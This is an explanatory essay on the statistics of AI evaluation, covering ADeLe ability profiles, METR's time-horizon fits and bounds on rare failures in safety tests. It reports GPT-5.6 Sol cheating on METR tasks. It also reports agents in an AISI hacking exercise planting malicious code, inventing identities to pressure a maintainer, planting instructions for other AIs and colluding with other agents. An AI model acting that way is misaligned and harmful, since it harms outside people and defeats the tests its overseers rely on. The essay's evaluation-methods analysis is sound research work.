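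OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the items one at a time on each scale, using a written description of every level and three example items per level. To check its ratings, five people rated 900 of the items, 50 for each scale, with three people per item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. The agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give. If the index was calculated in the usual way for six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of a little less than one level.

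The agreement is good, but all five raters were authors of the paper and knew what the scales were supposed to mean. Some individual ratings were also far apart. For example, the human raters rated a question about the results of fertilisation 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o rated it 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 AI systems that took the test, and its results were the easiest to predict. They were still the easiest to predict when Zhou and colleagues had another AI system, DeepSeek-V3, rate the items, so the reason is probably not that GPT-4o's ratings reflect which items are hard for it.

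### Reading an ability off a success curve

An ideal test battery would contain items for every combination of demand levels. With six levels on each of 19 scales, that would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues instead draw a separate curve for each scale. To measure a system's success at level 3 in logical reasoning, they take the items rated 3 for logical reasoning and discard any rated above 3 on another scale. They do the same for levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 and fit a falling logistic curve to the five pass rates.

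A system's ability is roughly the level at which this curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, about 3,800 items qualify. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passes 62% of them and has an ability of 4.3. If a tester filled the battery with copies of the hardest items, the overall pass rate would fall below 40%, but the pass rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

These profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, solved 90.5% of GSM8K but 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively, while a typical hard OlymMATH item has demands of around 4, and sometimes 5.

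The fitting procedure needs an extra assumption, because five pass rates often don't show where a strong system's curve would cross 50%. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary sixth point, a 0% pass rate at level 20, and give it half the total weight. If a system passes 60% of items at every level of some demand, its pass rates never cross 50%. The imaginary point makes a least-squares fit cross 50% at about level 4.9, and it makes the area under the curve, which is the paper's formal definition of ability, about 6.3.

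Some of the real data are close to this case. Zhou and colleagues found that success did not fall as the level of spatial and physical reasoning rose, among items where it was the highest demand or tied for highest. They attribute this to the chosen benchmarks containing little of this demand. The battery also has few good items at level 5. The best systems in the study, such as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, passed many of the level 5 items, so some of these systems' abilities lie beyond the range of the items. The problem must be worse for today's stronger systems.

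Each curve also attributes the whole fall in success to one demand, which is a more serious problem. The procedure discards items that have a higher demand on another ability, but it keeps items where the other demand is equal. Suppose a system has an ability of 5 in logic and 3 in mathematical knowledge, and the two combine by the product rule with the standard logistic curve. The system succeeds on 70% of items that demand level 4 in logic and no mathematics, but on 20% of items that demand level 4 in both. The procedure keeps both kinds of item, so the system's measured ability in logic depends on how many of each the battery contains.

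The ability values that Zhou and colleagues infer do not depend on other AI systems, which is a real advantage over item response theory. But their claim that the values are "completely independent of other tasks and AI systems" is too strong for tasks. They concede in the paper's supplement that the method depends on how the demands are correlated in the battery.

The same problem makes one of the paper's findings harder to interpret. Systems trained to reason at length scored higher in quantitative and logical reasoning, as expected, and also in modelling other minds, which the paper calls perhaps surprising. One item rated 5 for modelling other minds describes a celebrity who will suffer from gossip whether or not she denies it, and the task is to identify which conclusion must be true. A system could improve on such items by getting better at logic, without understanding people any better.

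### What correlated demands cost

A measurement model that estimates the effects of all the demands together can avoid this confusion, but only if the battery contains enough items that are high on one demand and low on another. Suppose 1,000 items are each either high or low on two demands, with half of the items high on each. The system passes about half of all the items, and each high demand lowers its pass rate by a fixed amount. If the correlation between the demands is r, the variance of each estimated effect is

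1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be with no correlation:

| Correlation | Items high on only one demand | Variance of each effect, relative to no correlation | Standard error of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 | 3.7 points |
| 0.8 | 100 | 2.8 | 5.3 points |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 | 7.3 points |

When two demands have a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs about 5,300 items to estimate each demand's effect as precisely as 1,000 items would allow if the demands were uncorrelated. Adding 50 items that are high on only one demand would help far more than adding 50 that are high on both or low on both. The same principle guided the choice of experiments on the cell-signalling model.

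The standard error of the two demands' combined effect falls from 4.5 points when the demands are uncorrelated to 3.2 points when their correlation is 0.9, because both demands are then high or both are low in nearly every item. A measurement model can therefore predict accurately for new items with the same correlation even while the separate effects remain uncertain.

In ADeLe, most correlations between demands are low or moderate. Zhou and colleagues report only two above 0.8, which link the scale for learning and abstraction to those for metacognition and logical reasoning. A correlation of 0.8 between two demands makes the variance of their estimated effects 2.8 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, but a battery of 16,108 items is easily large enough to compensate.

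Pairwise correlations can understate the problem when there are 18 scales. If one demand were always the average of two unrelated demands, its correlation with each would be only 0.71, but no number of items could isolate its effect. The severity of the problem depends on how well all the other scales together predict a given one. If correlation increased the variance of an estimated effect tenfold, 16,108 items would still give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for a demand that is high in half of them. The battery is therefore probably large enough to separate the effects of most of the common demands. The published profiles don't isolate these effects, because they come from 18 separate curves. The effects of demands that rarely reach high levels would remain uncertain under any method.

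Zhou and colleagues also made a smaller battery by removing most of the items whose ratings nearly matched those of other items. The remaining 6,179 items gave similar profiles, so thousands of the original items added little, and evaluators can save money by using the smaller battery. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks with "purer" items, which load on only a few demands.

### Good predictions and valid profiles

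The strongest evidence for ADeLe is that its ratings predict which items a system will pass. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict each system's results from the ratings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the random forest gives a randomly chosen passed item a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

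The average AUROC was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual pass rates by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones, so interpretable ratings carried over to new material better than patterns in the wording did.

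These predictions don't use the ability profiles, however. The random forest goes directly from an item's ratings to a chance of success, and it can manage with fewer ratings. Zhou and colleagues report these results:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most useful | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
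| Unusualness, amount of work and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | about 0.70 | about 0.70 |

On new benchmarks, six ratings predict almost as well as 19. The comparison slightly favours the six, because the researchers chose them using the same battery. Still, the predictions give little support for 18 separate abilities.

Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles directly with a simple formula. It takes the difference between a system's ability and the item's demand on each scale, converts each difference into a chance of success, and averages these chances with the item's guessability rating. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.729 for a random forest that used one overall difficulty rating. The comparison somewhat favors the random forest, which was trained on each system's results. Even so, the formula's result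 is much weaker evidence for the profiles than the 0.84 suggests.

*ADeLe v1.0*, the project's web page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes the profiles as comprehensively explaining what language models can and cannot do. The predictions don't justify a claim that strong. A better test would use systems with known differences, as with the 30 simulated agents. For example, it could use two versions of one system, only one of which had extra training in chemistry.

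The case for keeping all 18 scales rests on what tasks could require, not on current results. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks require a high level of one but not the other, even if today's systems are always good or bad at both. Before developers began training systems to reason at length, the reasoning scales might have distinguished poorly between systems, and a researcher who dropped them would have missed the later improvement. In *ADELE technical blog*, the same team likewise prefers to define abilities in advance instead of extracting them from a table of scores by factor analysis.

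An imagined task that demands one ability but not another shows that the two could vary separately, which is a good reason to include a scale for each in the ratings. But to estimate them separately for a particular system, the tester needs real items of that kind. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* took a more cautious approach. It screened its scales for reliability, kept 16, and published the correlations between their demands so that readers could see which scales the items barely distinguish.

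### From abilities to tendencies

Safety testers often want to know what an AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. The left–right bias in the Animal-AI layout is a simple example of such a tendency. This bias helps an agent when the reward is on one side and hinders the agent when it is on the other, so the layout can estimate the bias only because the tasks put rewards on both sides.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) uses measurement layouts to estimate the cooperative abilities of agents in the Melting Pot contest, where agents interact in groups. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add scales for tendencies, values and safety to ADeLe. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on both measurement layouts and ADeLe, lists recent talks on "propensities".

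The tester also has to separate an agent's tendencies from its abilities. An agent that fails to share a resource with its group may be unable to coordinate with the others, or it may not be inclined to share. To tell which, the tester would need some tasks in which cooperating is also the best way for the agent to earn its own reward, so that a failure to cooperate suggests a lack of ability.

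## METR's time horizon and its few long tasks

While ADeLe rates every item on 18 scales, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks only by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The measurement model has only two parameters per AI system, but for the strongest systems the tasks provide barely enough data to estimate them.

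A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a system can work alone. Systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR also cautions on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the code.

### From passes and fails to a horizon

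Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

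METR fits these results with the logistic curve for ability minus difficulty, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length)))

Because the difficulties come from people, METR can fit each AI system separately, which item response theory can't do. The slope sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it links the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon:

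80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/slope)

If a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 and about 1 hour 10 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

Large families of tasks would otherwise dominate the fit, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means it repeatedly samples families, tasks and attempts from its data, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons.

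### The tasks that fix a strong system's horizon

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. On the fitted curve, its chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a four-hour task, and 37% on a 30-hour task. The suite therefore contains no tasks that Opus 4.6 would fail nearly every time, according to the curve. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs both tasks that a system can do and tasks that it can't to bracket the system's ability.

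In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimated times.

Running the long tasks more often would help very little. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a strong system behaves in the same way on tasks near its horizon, and passes half of its attempts on the mixed ones, six attempts per task give this precision:

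| Tasks near the horizon | Standard error of the pass rate | Resulting error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 points | a factor of 3.8 |
| 10 | 13 points | a factor of 2.5 |
| 31 | 8 points | a factor of 1.7 |
| 72 | 5 points | a factor of 1.4 |

The last column assumes that the slope is 0.6 and that no other tasks contribute. With five tasks, unlimited attempts would reduce the standard error only from 19 points to 18.

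Shorter tasks also help estimate the time horizon, but only if the assumed curve is right. Even with them included, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The range for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean that the two systems could easily be equal, because both attempted the same tasks and METR resamples the tasks separately for each system. Comparing their results task by task would tell us more about which is better, though not how many hours to assign to either.

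### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result can also depend on what counts as a pass. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public system it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting its loopholes.

R&D World reports the three horizons that METR calculated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work.

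The range is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The 270-hour figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task, so it describes the fitted curve rather than anything METR saw the system do. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Adding more tasks with similar loopholes would not settle the matter, because METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

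### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the mistake in a note on its modelling assumptions. The program was supposed to find the horizon and slope with the highest likelihood. Instead, it maximised

10 × log-likelihood − slope²

The second term shrinks the slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that a system does equally well on tasks of every length, so there was no good reason to shrink the slope.

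A small change in slope moves the horizon most when the horizon is far from the lengths of most tasks. Suppose the data establish that a strong system passes 75% of two-hour tasks. Raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the system's 50% horizon from 12.5 hours to 9.6 hours. For a weak system that passes 25% of two-hour tasks, the same change raises the horizon from 19 to 25 minutes. If a system passes half of the two-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours whatever the slope.

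METR found this pattern in its own results. The penalty had made horizons too long for the strongest systems and too short for the weakest, with little effect on those in between. Earlier systems' 50% horizons therefore changed less when METR removed the penalty, although some of their 80% horizons changed more.

Failures on very easy tasks distort the slope in the same way. As tasks get shorter, the success rate predicted by the logistic curve soon approaches 100%. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task at 50%. The fitting program reduces this penalty by making the whole curve shallower.

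METR showed how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results to count it as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the results were now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Failures on tasks of a few minutes can add hours to a system's estimated 50% horizon, so that estimate is hard to defend as a measure of what the system can do on long tasks.

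METR also tried other curves, including some that allow occasional failures on trivial tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon, but generally not below the published range.

A few tasks had an equally large effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from five machine-learning research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR concludes that the choice of tasks is a larger source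 of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Uncertain human times

METR calculates its published ranges as if the length of each task were known. By its analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are likely to be overestimated, because a task can rank among the longest partly through an error that made it seem longer.

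To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent systems' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

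*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, included the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, which made the ranges for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

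The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in all these analyses. This makes sense, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error increased with task length, which could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

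### Slopes, higher reliability and separate domains

METR estimates a separate slope for each AI system. In its March note, it tested whether the data support that much detail by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results from the rest. A single slope for all systems predicted best among about a dozen alternatives. Differences between systems' slopes may be real, but estimating them added more noise than information. With the common slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours instead of 12.

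*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) makes the measurement model more complex in another way. It uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates also predict held-out results better. Results from all 26 systems help determine the curve, whereas a separate slope for each system has to be estimated from that system's results alone. The data seem to support more detail about the tasks than about each system.

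Critics often ask for a stricter standard than 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar. An 80% horizon of one or two hours also falls well within the range of task lengths in the suite. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve and on errors in task lengths, and in METR's analysis it changed more than the 50% horizon did when the shape of the curve changed.

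The time horizon is also ambiguous when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model with an 80% chance of passing a typical one-hour task may average less than 80% over all one-hour tasks, because the unusually hard ones pull the average down. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, favours the average.

METR cannot yet measure a 99% horizon reliably. It would be about 20 seconds using the slope of Opus 4.6 alone and about two minutes using the common slope. METR says that it would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

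Estimating separate horizons for software, machine learning and cybersecurity would leave even fewer long tasks for each estimate. If the 31 tasks of eight hours or more were spread evenly, each field would have about ten. Under the assumptions in the table above, the error in a horizon based only on long tasks would then grow from a factor of 1.7 to 2.5.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used separate benchmarks for other fields. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. But a single overall score for a field can't determine both a horizon and a slope. If a system passes 70% of a set of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 2.3 hours with a slope of 1 and 4.1 hours with a slope of 0.6. Two benchmarks with tasks of different lengths give a rough slope, but METR warns that the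 benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Real work and longer tasks

Some criticism concerns the kind of task more than the precision of the estimate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, drawn from a biased sample. METR has conceded much of this. It acknowledges on its web page that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors also wrote that many people overstate its precision.

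Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with the use of AI systems inside companies. He puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and says estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates use a general capability index to extend METR's trend to newer systems, so they aren't measurements. The 80% horizon Naam gives for Mythos Preview, about four hours, is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Some of this gap comes from whose time is counted, since an expert who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time METR records.

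A time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Across kinds of work, the success rate ranged from 25% for writing code that runs its trained systems to 79% for monitoring training runs. A single horizon for all this work would depend on how much of each kind the researchers delegated. Naam's comparison shows that METR's horizons don't transfer to such work, though they could still be right for METR's own tasks.

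METR published a new set of measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them as evidence on how far AI systems can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

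Longer tasks provide data for fitting the curve beyond 30 hours, which more attempts at the old tasks cannot do, but they are expensive to time. One person's time on a task typically differs from its true length by a factor of 2.2, and averaging four people's times reduces this to 1.5. A researcher's estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.9. To get four successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, plus the time spent on any failed attempts.

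## Rare harmful behaviour in safety tests

METR had few long tasks on which its strongest systems failed, and safety testers often see no failures at all in hundreds or thousands of trials. They test an AI system for behaviour such as deceiving a user or explaining how to make a poison. When the behaviour never appears, they have to work out how common it could still be.

### What a clean test rules out

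Suppose an AI system misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−np). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so

upper bound = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system with that rate would still misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses.

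If the tester divides the 3,000 trials among 30 categories of request, each category has 100 trials and a bound of 3%. Each bound has a 5% risk of being too low, so the risk that at least one of the 30 is too low can reach 79%. To have 95% confidence that all 30 hold at once, the tester can apply the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound a risk of 0.05/30. The 3 in the formula then becomes 6.4, and the bound for each category rises to about 6%. Lowering every bound to 0.1% would take 90,000 clean trials, or 192,000 if the bounds have to hold at once.

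A tester can avoid this problem by checking every transcript (the record of one conversation or run) for all 30 kinds of misbehaviour. Each kind then has 3,000 trials, but only if the system had an opportunity to misbehave in that way in every transcript. For example, a conversation about cooking provides no evidence of whether an agent would delete a company's files.

### Ten versions of each prompt

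Testers often get a large number of trials by rewording a smaller number of prompts. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 300 prompts in ten versions each, and the results for two versions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula that discounted related AI systems in item response theory, they are worth

3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 545

independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. If all versions of a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 300 independent trials and the bound would be 1%.

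When a test finds no failures, 545 is the worst case at this correlation. It applies if every prompt that fails at all does so in five or six of its ten versions. If some prompts fail in one version and others in all ten, the same overall failure rate involves more prompts, so the test is more likely to catch one. A common statistical model, which draws each prompt's failure rate from a beta distribution, gives a bound of 0.34%.

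The clean test provides no evidence about the correlation, because 3,000 passes look the same whether the versions are independent or identical. The tester has to estimate the correlation from something else, such as a milder misbehaviour that does occur in the test, or write more prompts that differ from one another.

### Intervals for a few failures

When a test has no failures, the usual standard error is zero, as it is for a perfect category score, so the 95% range is from 0 to 0. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 90% of tests with 100 trials will have no failures, and the range will miss the true rate in all of those tests.

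Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem extends beyond clean tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual range for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend either a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior or the Wilson interval, both of which were accurate at every sample size. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that differs from the observed rate by less than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This margin depends on p instead of the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero when there are no failures. If 100 trials produce no failures, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. This is slightly wider than the rule of three because it allows a 2.5% risk at each end.

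When Bowyer and colleagues simulated items in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size. The comparison favoured this model because it assumed the same process that had generated the data. In further simulations where the model's prior was wrong, its ranges were generally still at least as accurate as the usual ones.

### Ten bad runs out of 122

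On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven AI systems attempted a hacking exercise on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

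If the runs were independent, 10 bad runs out of 122 would mean a rate of 8.2%, with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine bad runs for Mythos 5:

| AI system | Runs | Bad runs | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
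| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The five other systems averaged about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so they are weak evidence of how often any one of these systems fails.

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same failure rate, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation also assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left messages on the software site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run might have gone differently if it had been tested alone.

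AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs provide only as much information as a third as many independent runs, the range for its failure rate widens to between 7% and 47%. This adjustment may still be too simple, because the chance of a bad run could depend on what earlier agents left behind. To measure each system's own rate, AISI would have to repeat the runs without giving any agent access to the others' accounts and files.

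The data are even weaker for individual types of action. AISI describes attempts to plant malicious code, deceive people, plant instructions for other AI systems to follow, and collaborate with other agents. The 19 actions are not independent observations, because an agent can take several of them while pursuing one plan. The number of runs with each type is more informative, but if a type occurred in one of 122 runs, its estimated rate ranges from 0.1% to 4.5%.

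The causes are also hard to separate. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. Seven systems, two networks and two kinds of prompt make 28 combinations, with about four runs in each. That is too few to estimate how much the faulty prompts raised the failure rate, but they were not the whole cause, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says that the behaviour was possible in these conditions, and that it can't yet say how likely it is in others.

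### Pooling the results of several systems

A hierarchical model estimates each group's rate together with how much rates vary between groups. It generalises the partial pooling used for category scores. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI (2025), presents a Bayesian framework for building such models of AI evaluations, where runs may belong to tasks and tasks to broader domains. They designed it for both agent tests and question-and-answer benchmarks.

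A much simpler version shows what pooling would do to the 122 runs. It pulls each system's rate towards the overall rate of 8.2%, as if the analyst had already seen some extra runs at that rate:

estimate = (bad runs + 0.082 × extra runs) / (runs + extra runs)

| Extra runs | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | A system with nine clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
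| 20 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 12.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

With 20 extra runs, the system that never misbehaved gets a higher estimate than GPT-5.6 Sol, because nine clean runs are too few to move the estimate far from the average. The analyst has to infer how much to pool from the differences between only seven systems. If the runs are again treated as independent and the 44 other runs were spread evenly, the results are 1.6 times as probable with five extra runs as with 20, and about 5.5 times as probable with five as with 100. The evidence therefore supports weak pooling but doesn't settle the amount.

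When no category has any failures, the amount of pooling depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose a test runs 100 trials in each of 30 categories and finds no failures. The chance of this result is 37% if the true failure rate is 1% in one category and zero in the other 29. It is also 37% if the rate is 0.033% in all 30, so the test can't distinguish a serious weakness in one category from a slight one in every category.

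*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping in the data gave biased estimates. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups, as METR's does, accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted a lot with the data available. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to changes in the data. This stability is useful, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior would also keep them stable.

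### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only the result of each trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly not elicit it in a single trial, but it is more dangerous than one that elicits it once in a billion.

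Their method extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These are rough estimates of the worst prompt to expect in 100 and in 1,000. Their natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, so ten times as many prompts shrank the logarithm by a third. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion:

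| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities so that the assumed pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line to them. The pattern comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line has only two parameters, but they estimate both from ten prompts, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further they extrapolate.

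The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester with access to the system's output probabilities can calculate without generating any text. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time.

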